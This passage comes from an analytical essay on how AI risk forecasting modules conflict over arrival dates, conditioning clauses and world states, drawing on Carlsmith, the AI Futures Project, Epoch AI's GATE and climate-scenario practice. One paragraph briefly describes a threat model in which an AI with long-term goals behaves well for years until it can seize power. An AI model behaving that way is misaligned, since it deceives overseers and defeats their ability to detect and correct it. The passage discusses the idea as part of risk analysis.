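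Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress due to AI. They warn that this is a much larger effect than making researchers 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. In the research equation of Kwa's model, if output rises with labour to the power of 0.3, which is within Kwa's range, and computing power stays the same, 1.7 times the labour gives only 1.17 times the output. Getting 1.7 times the output would need almost six times the labour. Confusing the two quantities in a module would therefore badly distort its estimate of how far automation had gone.

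The acceleration surprised the model's builders and had been unlikely under the model itself. Less than three months earlier, even the version with Kokotajlo's estimates, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. The team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The corrections made in 2025 had moved the forecast date later by years, and the evidence from 2026 reversed most of that shift. Lifland and colleagues have examined the model's parameters and structure to find out why it underestimated the acceleration, but have not reached a firm conclusion.

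## Modules that assume different arrival dates

A module can depend on an arrival date without having a variable for it. Suppose safety researchers estimate a 10% chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. They assume it will arrive around 2050, after another 25 years of work on controlling it, but they record only the 10%. If a timeline module later moves the arrival to 2030, the catastrophe module has no input for the new date, so the combined model still uses 10%.

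### Dates hidden inside modules

When a module's assumed arrival date isn't stated, it can usually be found in the reasoning behind an estimate. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) puts a 40% chance on the premise that safe AI systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use. Carlsmith expected full control over an AI's objectives to be very difficult, but added that "50 years is a long time to make progress". The 40% estimate therefore depends partly on an assumption of decades of safety research.

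Definitions can also contain dates. Carlsmith counts AI as advanced if it beats the best humans at tasks that bring significant power "in today's world", meaning the world of 2021. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI relative to how well professionals performed in 2025. If AI tools make professionals much better at their jobs by 2040, an AI could meet the Institute's definition and still be worse than the people it competes with.

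A policy module may assume that a law is in force when AI arrives. Suppose the risk is 20% without a licensing law and 10% with one, and the law takes effect in 2030. If AI is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2040, there is only a 50% chance that the law will be in force by then, so the correct risk is 15%. A policy module that supplies 10% leaves out the case in which AI arrives before the law.

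An economic module might count years from 2025. If a timeline module built in 2030 gives an arrival time of "five years", the economic module will place the arrival of AI in 2030 instead of 2035. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* also uses a fixed date. Its simulation starts in January 2026, and human research labour doubles every year until 2029, then grows by 10% a year. Restarting the simulation in January 2028 with updated figures, but without moving the 2029 switch, would give one year of rapid growth instead of three.

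A recent publication can also rely on old inputs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, Brendan Halstead notes that nobody had updated the model's input series since December, although Halstead had since come to expect more spending on AI.

### Four ways for dates to conflict

- **Different expected dates.** The timeline module expects AI in 2030, and the catastrophe module assumes 2050.
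- **One date in place of a distribution.** The timeline module considers 2030 and 2060 equally likely, but passes on only the average, 2045.
- **Different end years.** One module gives the chance that AI arrives before 2100, and the next gives the chance of a catastrophe by 2070.
- **Estimates from different years.** A modeller combines a risk estimate from 2021 with a timeline from November 2026.

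These faults can occur together but need different corrections. For example, using the same average date of 2045 in all modules removes a conflict between expected dates but still leaves out the rest of the distribution.

### A risk that halves every ten years

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% if AI arrives in 2030, and halves for every ten years that it arrives later, because researchers learn how to control it. For an arrival in year t, the risk is

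r(t) = 40% × (1/2)^((t − 2030)/10)

In this example, the probability of catastrophe is 40% if AI arrives in 2030, 20% if it arrives in 2040, 10% in 2050 and 5% in 2060. A catastrophe module calibrated to 2050 uses 10% for every arrival date, so if AI arrives in 2030, its estimate is a quarter of the correct figure.

Now suppose that AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2060. Out of 100 futures, 50 have the early arrival and 20 of those end in catastrophe. The other 50 have the late arrival, and on average 2.5 of those end in catastrophe. The correct risk is 22.5%. Applying the formula to the mean arrival date, 2045, gives only 14.1%.

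The difference comes from the curvature of the risk function. Moving the arrival from 2045 to 2030 adds 25.9 percentage points to the risk, while moving it to 2060 removes only 9.1. The average of these two changes is the missing 8.4 points. Jensen's inequality is the general rule that if a curve bends upwards, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average input.

A standard approximation shows what determines the size of the error:

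error ≈ ½ × (curvature at the mean date) × (variance of the arrival date)

Curvature here means the second derivative of r, which is about 0.068 percentage points per year squared in 2045. The variance is 15² = 225, so the approximation gives 7.6 points, close to the actual 8.4. Because the variance is the square of the spread, halving the spread removes about three quarters of the error. If the two possible dates were mid-2037 and mid-2052, the correct risk would be 16.1%, 2 points above the figure for the mean date.

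Passing on the median arrival date instead of the mean doesn't solve the problem. If AI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2030, with a risk of 40%, and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060, with a risk of 5%, the median date is 2030. Using that date gives a risk of 40%, but the correct risk is the weighted average, 26%.

### If later arrival is not safer

Waiting might not reduce the risk. Carlsmith describes how failures of increasing severity could lead to product recalls, laws and treaties that reduce it, much as nuclear accidents contributed to countries like the United States using less nuclear power. But Carlsmith also describes how correction could fail. Safe methods might make AI more expensive or less capable, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. An AI with long-term goals might also behave well for years after deployment, until it had a better chance of seizing power,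 so people would learn little from the years without failures.

Some dangers might grow if AI arrives later. Carlsmith notes that misaligned AI could make more use of a heavily automated economy than of one that depends on human workers. Kokotajlo suspects that a late arrival could bring a very fast takeoff, which might also increase the danger.

The next table shows the effect of different assumptions when 2030 and 2060 are equally likely. All the figures are invented.

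| Risk as arrival gets later | 2030 | 2045 (mean date) | 2060 | Correct risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every ten years | 40% | 14.1% | 5% | 22.5% |
| Stays the same | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Rises in a straight line | 10% | 17.5% | 25% | 17.5% |
| Doubles every ten years | 5% | 14.1% | 40% | 22.5% |
| Stays high until a late breakthrough | 40% | 35% | 5% | 22.5% |

If the risk is the same whenever AI arrives, the catastrophe module's result depends only on whether AI arrives, not when. If the risk rises linearly with the arrival date, using the mean date gives the right answer, but a module calibrated to a different date is still wrong. Risk that doubles every ten years produces exactly the same averaging error as risk that halves, because both curves bend upwards. Assuming arrival in 2050 has a different effect under doubling, though, because it gives a risk of 20% when an arrival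 in 2030 should give 5%. With a late breakthrough, the curve bends downwards, so using the mean date overstates the risk.

The objection shows that ignoring arrival dates doesn't always make AI look too safe. Ignoring them can still distort the estimate unless the risk is the same whatever the arrival date, and few people who work on the question seem to think it is. Lifland and colleagues, for example, want an industry-wide pause because they believe companies are not on track to align an AI that could arrive in 2027. Their belief is a judgment rather than a measurement, but their recommendation only makes sense if extra time can lower the risk.

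### How far apart published dates are

The arrival dates a modeller could choose from in late 2026 span more than 20 years, and they apply to different milestones under different conditions.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
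| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| METR, February 2026 | Automation of more than 99% of AI research and development | Median 2032, at current rates of progress |
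| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047, if this happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if this happens before 2100 |

In the institute's survey, published in June 2026, experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) both gave an 80% chance that the milestone would come before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would come in 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance that it would come in 2065 or earlier.

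Multiplying the experts' forecast by that 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, so leaving out the condition "before 2100" makes AGI look seven or eight years closer than the panel expects. These results are approximate because they combine medians of the experts' separate answers.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the closest match to the panel's AGI, but it has to surpass top experts, while the panel's AGI only has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile. Yet Lifland and colleagues consider it 35–65% likely before 2028, and the panel gives AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. Part of the gap may come from the panel's other requirements, which include a limit on cost and the agreement of most panelists, and part from the possibility of a slowdown, which Lifland and colleagues set aside. The rest seems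 to reflect real disagreement or the six months between the two forecasts.

The choice of arrival date matters a great deal in a model where the risk halves every ten years. Extending the formula back to 2027 gives a risk of 49%, compared with 10% for 2050.

### How quickly estimates go out of date

These forecasts can change a lot in six months. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months after the AI Futures Model came out. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November the whole team expected one in 2027. Redwood Research's forecast in the table is almost double its writer's earlier estimate of roughly 15%.

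Benchmark forecasts can become outdated even faster. On January 14, 2026, Cotra's median prediction was that by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with a 50% success rate (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). The best AI at the time managed tasks of about five hours. By March 5, METR had measured about 12 hours for a newer one. The measurement was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, but taken at face value, it covered more than half of the year's predicted doublings in task length in seven weeks.

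Even a single survey can mix old and new information. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on April 20, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the panel's median forecasts for the end of the year fell between 3 and 4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. People who answered in the last few days could have known that a model had almost reached the year-end forecast.

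No standard correction can update an old date, because forecasts don't always move in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. It also points out that an average can change just because different people are forecasting. The institute avoided this problem when measuring changes in its panel's views on AI's impact. It compared answers that the same 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart, and found that both groups had come to expect a larger impact by 2040.

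A forecast of when AI will arrive needs adjusting simply because time has passed. Suppose a 2021 forecast gave AI a 65% chance of arriving by 2070, including a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. If AI hasn't arrived by then, that 5% is ruled out, and the chance of arrival by 2070 falls to 60 out of the remaining 95, or about 63%. This calculation leaves out what researchers have learned since 2021, which may matter much more.

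### Annual and cumulative risk

A probability of catastrophe means little without a period. A constant annual risk a adds up over n years to

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − a)^n

Carlsmith's 5% estimate of catastrophe covers the 49 years from 2021 to 2070. Spread evenly, it is about 0.1% a year. A module that used 5% as the annual risk would calculate a 92% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

To convert a risk estimate to a different period, a modeller needs to know both the period it covers and how the risk is distributed within that period. AI risk is unlikely to be constant, since AI that doesn't exist yet can't cause a catastrophe. In the example with equally likely arrivals in 2030 and 2060, the total risk of 22.5% over the 45 years from 2026 to 2070 is equivalent to a constant 0.56% a year. A policy module that used this rate for the five years from 2027 to 2031 would get 2.8%. If any catastrophe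 follows arrival at once, the correct figure is 20%, because all of the risk from the early arrival falls in 2030.

### Reusing Carlsmith's chain

Carlsmith chose 2070 because many readers could expect to live to see whether the claims were true, and noted that the main arguments don't need a particular date. But the probabilities depend on the date, because each is conditional on the premises before it.

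| Premise | Probability | Connection to dates |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI that plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | Uses forecasts from early 2021 |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | In 2021 it was unclear whether systems like GPT-3 planned at all |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 40% | Allows for up to 50 years of research |
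| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Expects smaller failures first, with time to respond |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | Depends on how quickly AI improves after the first failures |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives 5.1%. Carlsmith invites readers with other forecasts to replace the 65% timeline estimate. If someone who expects this kind of AI within a few years raises it to 95% and keeps the rest, the total becomes 7.5%. But this reader no longer expects 50 years of safety research. If they therefore raise the third premise from 40% to 60%, the total becomes 11.3%, and this second change adds more than the new timeline did.

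Only events by 2070 count, so an earlier arrival of AI also raises the probability of the fourth and fifth premises, even if AI is no more dangerous. If AI arrives in 2065, the damage and the loss of control have to happen within five years, compared with 40 years if it arrives in 2030. Carlsmith states that the numbers are for 2070 in particular, and that a later end year would increase them.

Carlsmith's chain estimates risk by 2070, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Without its first premise, the chain gives a 7.9% risk if the AI becomes possible by 2070. Multiplying this by the panel's 80% gives 6.3%, which is not the risk by either year. The panel's forecast implies a little over a 60% chance of AGI by 2070, which would give a risk of about 5%. That figure still assumes the panel's AGI is the same thing as Carlsmith's power-seeking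 planner.

To reuse the estimate properly, a modeller would have to ask for the five later probabilities again, for several possible arrival dates and one end year. Carlsmith later revised his estimate to more than 10%, but in the note announcing the change he didn't say which premises had changed, so a modeller can't combine the revised figure with a new timeline instead.

Leaving out the date creates a different problem. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) adapts Carlsmith's argument, replacing "by 2070" with "in the not-too-distant future", and notes that its claims are not identical to Carlsmith's. The looser wording is reasonable for reviewing evidence, but Carlsmith's 65% can't be applied to it because a reader might take it to mean ten years or fifty.

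### Passing whole distributions

The repair has two parts. The timeline module passes on the probability of arrival in each year, p(t), and the catastrophe module supplies a risk for each arrival year instead of a single number. If r(t, T) is the probability that a catastrophe happens by year T given that AI arrives in year t, the joined model calculates

P(catastrophe by T) = sum over all years t up to T of p(t) × r(t, T)

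With equal chances of arrival in 2030 and 2060, this gives the correct 22.5% if catastrophes follow arrival immediately. If they are instead spread evenly over the 20 years after arrival, and the end year is 2070, only half of the risk from an arrival in 2060 counts, so the total is 21.3%. If new evidence raises the chance of arrival in 2030 to 80%, the modeller changes p(t) but not r. With immediate catastrophes, the risk rises to 33%.

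Rough versions of both inputs are often enough. The quarters of the institute's expert forecast end in 2039, 2050, 2065 and 2100, and a modeller could represent them by their approximate midpoints, 2033, 2045, 2058 and 2083. For those dates, the risk that halves every ten years is 32.5%, 14.1%, 5.7% and 1.0%, averaging 13.3%. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives 10.7%. Using the median date alone gives 10% before that multiplication and 8% after it.

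Some published forecasts don't contain enough information for this. Redwood Research's figure for the end of 2028 is one point on a curve, and a modeller would have to guess the rest. The catastrophe specialists also have more work, because they have to estimate the risk for perhaps four arrival dates instead of one. They can interpolate between those dates, unless they expect a sudden change such as a new law. Both groups should record when they made their estimates, so that others can see which inputs predate important evidence.

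The risk function also needs an explanation of why the risk changes over time. In the example, the risk halves because safety research continues. If a government delays AI from 2030 to 2040 by banning large training runs, and the ban also stops researchers from testing their methods on advanced systems, the risk in 2040 could be much closer to 40% than to the formula's 20%.

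## Modules that assume different states of the world

A module's world state is the set of background facts it takes as given, such as how many companies compete, what the law requires and whether countries are at war. Two modules can use the same milestone, baseline and date but assume different world states. For example, a ban on large training runs changes the date when AI arrives, but it also changes the world state, because governments have then shown that they can stop companies.

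Forecasters sometimes attach a conditioning clause to an estimate to specify part of the world state it assumes. For example, the forecast "a 50% chance by 2047, assuming no major war" applies only if there is no major war. Without the clause, the forecast would still look complete, but it would make a different claim.

### The clause in the AI Impacts surveys

The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire for AI researchers defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and separately asks respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Grace and colleagues repeated this instruction in 2023, and their abstract states the condition alongside the 2047 forecast.

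The condition is easy to miss because it isn't part of the survey's definition of HLMI. AI Impacts' web page on human-level AI quotes the definition without the condition, which is reasonable for a page about definitions. But a modeller who took the definition from that page and the year 2047 from a news story would not learn that the forecast sets aside wars and other disasters that stop research.

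Respondents may also have interpreted the wording differently. A treaty against training large AI systems would leave most of science untouched, so some may have ignored the possibility of such a treaty while others allowed for it. The clause also excludes futures in which weaker AI causes a disaster that halts research before HLMI arrives. Those futures matter to a catastrophe module that covers disasters from weaker AI.

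The question about automating every occupation had no such clause, but a rough calculation suggests that the omission explains little of the 69-year gap between the two forecasts. The forecast for occupations was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, which implies roughly 15–20% by 2047, compared with 50% for tasks. For the clause to explain the whole difference, respondents would have to see a 60–70% chance of a disruption before 2047, even if any disruption made automation impossible.

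The survey used another condition, that HLMI will exist at some point, when it asked how good or bad HLMI's long-run effects would be. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey's scenarios were unclear about what the AI could do and when. His complaint about capabilities is harsh, since the survey defines HLMI, but his complaint about timing is fair for this question. As written, the question allows one respondent to picture HLMI in 2030 with companies racing each other and another to picture it in 2090 under a treaty.

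### Dropping a clause

Suppose a timeline module gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date if there is no major disruption. Let A be the arrival of AI and D a disruption. If a disruption has a 20% chance of happening, and would reduce the chance of arrival to 10%, the overall probability of arrival is

P(A) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

A modeller who drops the clause uses 50%, which is 8 percentage points too high. In general,

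error = P(D) × (P(A | no D) − P(A | D))

Dropping the clause does little harm if a disruption is very unlikely or would hardly affect AI.

Replacing 50% with 42% is not always enough. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if AI arrives in a world without disruption, but 50% if it arrives during one, perhaps because governments at war use it without testing it. The correct risk is then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.09

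Multiplying the corrected 42% by the catastrophe module's 20% gives only 8.4%, because the calculation applies the peacetime risk to AI that arrives in wartime. If both modules assume no disruption, the combined model gives 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. This is the correct risk for a world without disruption, but the modeller has to state that condition with the result.

Modules' assumptions can also contradict each other. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. If a policy module estimates the risk under a strict licensing law, the combined model assumes that companies are both held back and not held back. Arithmetic can't fix this, so someone has to forecast the arrival date under the law.

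### The world inside GATE

Most of a module's world state has no clause, because it is built into the equations. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the world economy, is a good example because its documentation discusses its limits at length. It has three modules:

1. The AI development module converts spending on chips, factories, data centres and research into effective compute.
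2. The AI automation module converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the amount of AI labour available for each task.
3. The macroeconomic module combines AI with human labour and other capital to calculate economic output. The economy reinvests part of this output in AI, which closes the loop.

Effective compute counts better software as additional computing power, as in the AI Futures Model. In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of the effective compute used in the largest training run. Suppose AI can do 10% of tasks at the start of this line, and full automation requires ten tenfold increases in effective compute. After five tenfold increases, AI can do 55% of tasks.

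Epoch AI acknowledges that this single index does not distinguish improvements that make existing abilities cheaper from those that give AI new abilities. It adds that some training steps must run one after another, so more chips may not speed them up. Milestones in automation could therefore come earlier or later than the model predicts. The index is even less suitable as an input to a risk module, because an improvement that makes customer service ten times cheaper could raise the index as much as one that enables AI to design weapons.

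In the AI Futures Model, effective compute describes the training of a particular AI. In GATE, the term also covers the whole economy's stock, which is divided between training new systems and running existing ones. If a tenth of the stock goes into the largest training run, passing the total to a model that expects the figure for one AI would overstate that AI's effective compute by a factor of ten. GATE reports the largest training run separately, so a modeller can use that figure instead.

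In GATE, one imaginary planner makes all the saving and investment decisions to maximise the value of a typical household's consumption over time. Epoch AI chose this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much computing power automation will require.

Two optional additions relax these assumptions. One makes the planner undervalue research, as companies might if others could copy their discoveries. The other makes the planner uncertain about automation, including whether it will level off before AI can do every task. Even then, the simulated world always allows full automation eventually, because Epoch AI was mainly interested in the economic effects of the transition to AGI. All of GATE's growth forecasts therefore implicitly assume that AI can eventually do every task.

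Epoch AI describes several other simplifications and their likely effects:

| Simplification | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| No productivity growth outside AI | The economic effects of AI may be much too small, because the model leaves out AI's contribution to research in general |
| No limits on training data | Automation may come too early |
| No competing companies | The pace and pattern of progress may be wrong, and the model has no prices, wages or interest rates |
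| A fixed set of tasks that differ only in complexity | The model leaves out new kinds of work for people and the slower progress of AI at physical tasks |
| Displaced workers change jobs immediately or never work again | The model leaves out retraining and temporary unemployment |

These simplifications are sensible for a starting point, which is how Epoch AI presents GATE. Epoch AI also points out that others can easily build the AI development module into models with different assumptions about the economy. That module takes spending as an input, so modellers can enter higher figures if they expect companies to spend more than the planner does. The planner assumption causes problems when someone uses the results of all three modules together.

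### A thought experiment with GATE and rival powers

Suppose a modeller passes automation forecasts from Epoch AI's GATE to a risk module whose builders assume competing companies and states. No one is known to have done this, and all the numbers here are invented. The risk module gives a 20% chance of catastrophe if full automation takes eight years, and the chance halves with every additional four years because rivals have more time to test their systems.

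If GATE's planner reaches full automation in 12 years, the joined model gives a risk of 10%. But competing companies might take only eight years, because each fears another will get there first, and the risk would be 20%. They might also take 16 years, because none wants to pay for research the others can copy, and the risk would be 5%. So the modeller can't tell whether 10% is too high or too low.

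The benevolent planner in GATE cares only about consumption, and no catastrophe in the model can end that consumption. The planner therefore has no reason to delay AI for safety, so its benevolence does not make GATE's forecast a slow case. The forecast represents neither a race nor a world that cooperates to reduce risk.

The mismatch would also distort policy comparisons. Suppose a tax on chips delays full automation in GATE from year 12 to year 16, so the joined model shows the risk falling from 10% to 5%. GATE has one planner for the whole world, so nobody escapes the tax. In the risk module's world, a rival state might refuse to impose the tax and reach full automation in year 13. The risk would then fall only to 8.4%.

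If the risk module simulates a war that destroys chip factories in year five, GATE's planner will still invest in year six as if the factories were standing. Two-way coupling could feed the destruction back into GATE, but GATE would then compute how a single planner would respond, rather than how countries at war would.

Epoch AI lists a version of GATE with market competition as future work. Until then, a modeller could use GATE's settings to make the planner invest more or less in research, and estimate the risk for each forecast. This would represent a faster or slower race, but not a company's decision to keep a dangerous result secret or release a system untested. Epoch AI discusses competition between companies, so rivalry between states would need a separate model.

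### A lost common cause

Two modules can together give the wrong result even when their assumptions don't contradict each other. This happens when the same background fact affects both modules and each team averages over it separately.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research progresses fast. AI arrives by the deadline with a probability of 80% if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. If AI arrives by then, it causes a catastrophe with a probability of 40% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. Out of 100 futures, 50 have fast progress, 40 of those have AI by the deadline, and 16 of those 40 end in catastrophe. Of the 50 with slow progress, 10 have AI by the deadline, and 1 of those 10 ends in catastrophe. In total, 17 of the 100 futures end in catastrophe, so the correct risk is 17%.

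Suppose the timeline team averages 80% and 20% and supplies 50%, and the catastrophe team averages 40% and 10% and supplies 25%. The joined model multiplies these averages and gets 12.5%, about a quarter below the correct 17%.

The timeline team's 50% is correct. The catastrophe team gave fast and slow progress equal weight, but 40 of the 50 futures in which AI arrives have fast progress. The probability of catastrophe given arrival is therefore

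0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

Multiplying this by 50% gives the correct 17%. The catastrophe team could not have known the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 without the timeline team's results.

The missing 4.5 percentage points are the covariance of the two probabilities, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. With fast progress, the chance of arrival is 30 points above average and the risk is 15 points above average. With slow progress, they are below average by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.15, or 0.045. If slow progress were the more dangerous case, with a risk of 40% compared with 10% for fast progress, the correct total would be 8% and the joined model's 12.5% would be too high.

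The AI Futures Project's models contain a similar link, since fast takeoff was twice as common in simulations where AI arrived early as in all simulations. Modellers can preserve this link by running both modules separately for fast and slow progress, multiplying the results within each case, and then averaging across the cases. But each additional yes-or-no fact about the world doubles the number of cases, so five facts produce 32 and ten produce 1,024. Modellers cannot ask experts about all of them, so they have to choose a few.

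### Shared pathways in climate research

Climate researchers agreed on a common set of scenarios. *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017) describes five pathways, or SSPs, each a story of how the world could develop this century. Teams of experts wrote the stories and turned them into tables of assumptions about matters such as technology and lifestyles. Other teams projected population, education, urbanisation and economic growth for each pathway. Six integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and land use, then used these projections to calculate emissions.

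Scientists who study crops and scientists who study power stations can therefore assume the same population and the same growth. *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (April 2026) reported that these scenarios are the basis for the framework used in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assessments and for a major set of climate model experiments. *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework* (2020) found that researchers in many fields had adopted the framework and that it largely met their immediate needs, with some mixed successes.

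The basic pathways contain no new climate policies. Modellers add these through shared policy assumptions, which have to fit each pathway's story. In SSP3, a world of regional rivalry, poorer countries join a global climate agreement only between 2030 and 2050. A modeller who combined SSP3's population with immediate worldwide cooperation would be mixing assumptions from two different worlds.

The models could not achieve some combinations even with the matching policies. The climate targets were limits on radiative forcing, the extra energy that the climate system retains, in watts per square metre (W/m²). In SSP3, none of the models could limit forcing to 2.6 W/m², a target in line with keeping warming below 2°C. Rogelj, Popp and colleagues tested the harder target of 1.9 W/m² in *Scenarios towards limiting global-mean temperature increase below 1.5°C*. The table shows their results next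 to the approximate forcing without new policies, from *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios*.

| Pathway | Forcing in 2100 without new policies | Models that reached 1.9 W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1: sustainable growth | 5 W/m² | All six |
| SSP2: continuation of past trends | 6.5 W/m² | Four |
| SSP3: regional rivalry | 7 W/m² | None |
| SSP4: inequality | 6.5 W/m² | One of the three that tried |
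| SSP5: growth based on fossil fuels | 8.5 W/m² | Two of the four that tried |

In SSP4, for example, poorer countries have little control over emissions from land, and richer countries are reluctant to store carbon dioxide underground. A study that combined the unequal society of SSP4 with the mild climate of the 1.9 target would therefore describe a world that most of the models could not produce.

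Mismatched combinations can also exaggerate the danger. Riahi and colleagues found that only SSP5 reached a forcing of about 8.5 W/m² without new policies. People in SSP5 are rich and well educated, so they can adapt to climate change relatively easily. A study that combined the climate of SSP5 with the poor and divided society of SSP3 would predict more suffering than either pathway implies. Riahi and colleagues suggest studying such a case by developing a separate scenario, such as a version of SSP3 with faster growth.

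A model may fail to reach a target that the world could reach, because the model lacks a technology, limits how quickly a technology can spread or can't calculate a solution at very high prices. Rogelj and colleagues point out that the costs of renewable energy fell further than even optimistic scenarios had predicted 20 years earlier. If no AI risk model can combine intense rivalry with a long pause, modellers should treat that combination with suspicion but not give it a probability of zero.

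The pathways also omit the effects of climate change on the economy. Growth in SSP5 continues as projected, however hot the planet becomes. A shared AI scenario with fixed growth would have a more serious version of this flaw, because its economy would keep growing after a catastrophe.

### Modules for the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon dioxide is the damage in dollars from emitting one more metric ton of it. A U.S. government working group used to estimate it by averaging the results of three models. The group gave the models the same scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions and the same range for the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, but each model calculated temperature and damage differently.

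The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), which reviewed the method at the group's request, found that the models' climate calculations differed significantly even with the same climate sensitivity. The differences came from choices that the models' developers had made without coordinating, so the average combined inconsistent assumptions. The differences would have been informative if they had represented competing scientific theories.

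The committee recommended a single framework with four modules. A socioeconomic module projects population, output and emissions; a climate module calculates temperature and sea level; a damage module estimates the cost of the effects in money; and a discounting module converts future damage into its value today. Specialists can review the module in their own field, and everyone can see what passes between the modules.

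The design also accounts for causes that several modules share. Economic growth, for example, affects emissions, the value of what climate change can damage, and the discount rate (the annual rate at which future money counts for less). The National Academies recommended asking experts to forecast emissions under particular scenarios of population and income. The discounting module then calculates one present value for each state of the world.

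For example, suppose an extra quantity of carbon dioxide causes damage in 50 years. In a rich future the damage is $200 and the discount rate is 4%, so its present value is about $28. In a poor future the damage is $100 and the rate is 2%, so its present value is about $37. If both futures are equally likely, the correct average present value is about $33. Averaging the damage and the discount factors separately and then multiplying them gives about $38, because it partly applies the poor future's low discount rate to the rich future's larger damage.

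The committee considered missed feedback the main risk of its approach. For example, damage to crops or the economy could change later emissions, but a one-way chain of modules would not show this. *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates in March 2017, shortly after the committee's report came out. The group therefore had little chance to try the advice, and the case for the framework at that point rested on its reasoning rather than a record of better estimates.

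### Shared scenarios for AI

AI risk modellers have no equivalent of the SSPs, but some have started to reuse one another's scenarios. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (October 2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) both use numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. The probability is about 40% under a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. *Agreements Have a Clock* also uses the example's assumption that a rival is six months behind the leader.

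Shared numbers make the two studies easier to compare, but their use of the same 75% adds no evidence for that figure, since both copied it from one team's judgment. *Agreements Have a Clock* warns that its numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of catastrophe risk, and it also reports results for a risk of 25%.

The 40% figure also assumes a state of the world that neither study kept. Both studies represent the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause with no growth in computing power, and both state that this is their own assumption. Representing it this way could make pauses look too effective. A probability of catastrophe p corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − p), which is 1.386 for 75% and 0.511 for 40%, so the modelled pause has to lower the hazard by 0.875. If half of that reduction came from assessors who kept dangerous systems off the market and half from the extra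 time, a pause without assessors would leave a hazard of 0.949, or a risk of 61% instead of 40%.

A larger set of shared scenarios might hide disagreement. If every team assumes that AI arrives in 2030, that two companies lead and that regulation is light, their results may be similar only because they share these assumptions, and readers could mistake this for a consensus. Whoever writes the scenarios also decides which futures the teams consider. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would probably choose growth rates of a few percent, while Cotra defined transformative AI by growth of at least 20%.

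Climate scenarios give this worry some support. The National Academies noted that the working group had weighted its five scenarios equally without justifying the choice, and that the five did not cover the uncertainty in important variables. Among 263 baseline scenarios in an IPCC collection, average economic growth ranged only from 1.1% to 2.5% a year, a much narrower range than the historical record suggests. The committee also pointed out that the SSPs were never meant to represent uncertainty. Treating them as five equally likely futures is therefore a misuse.

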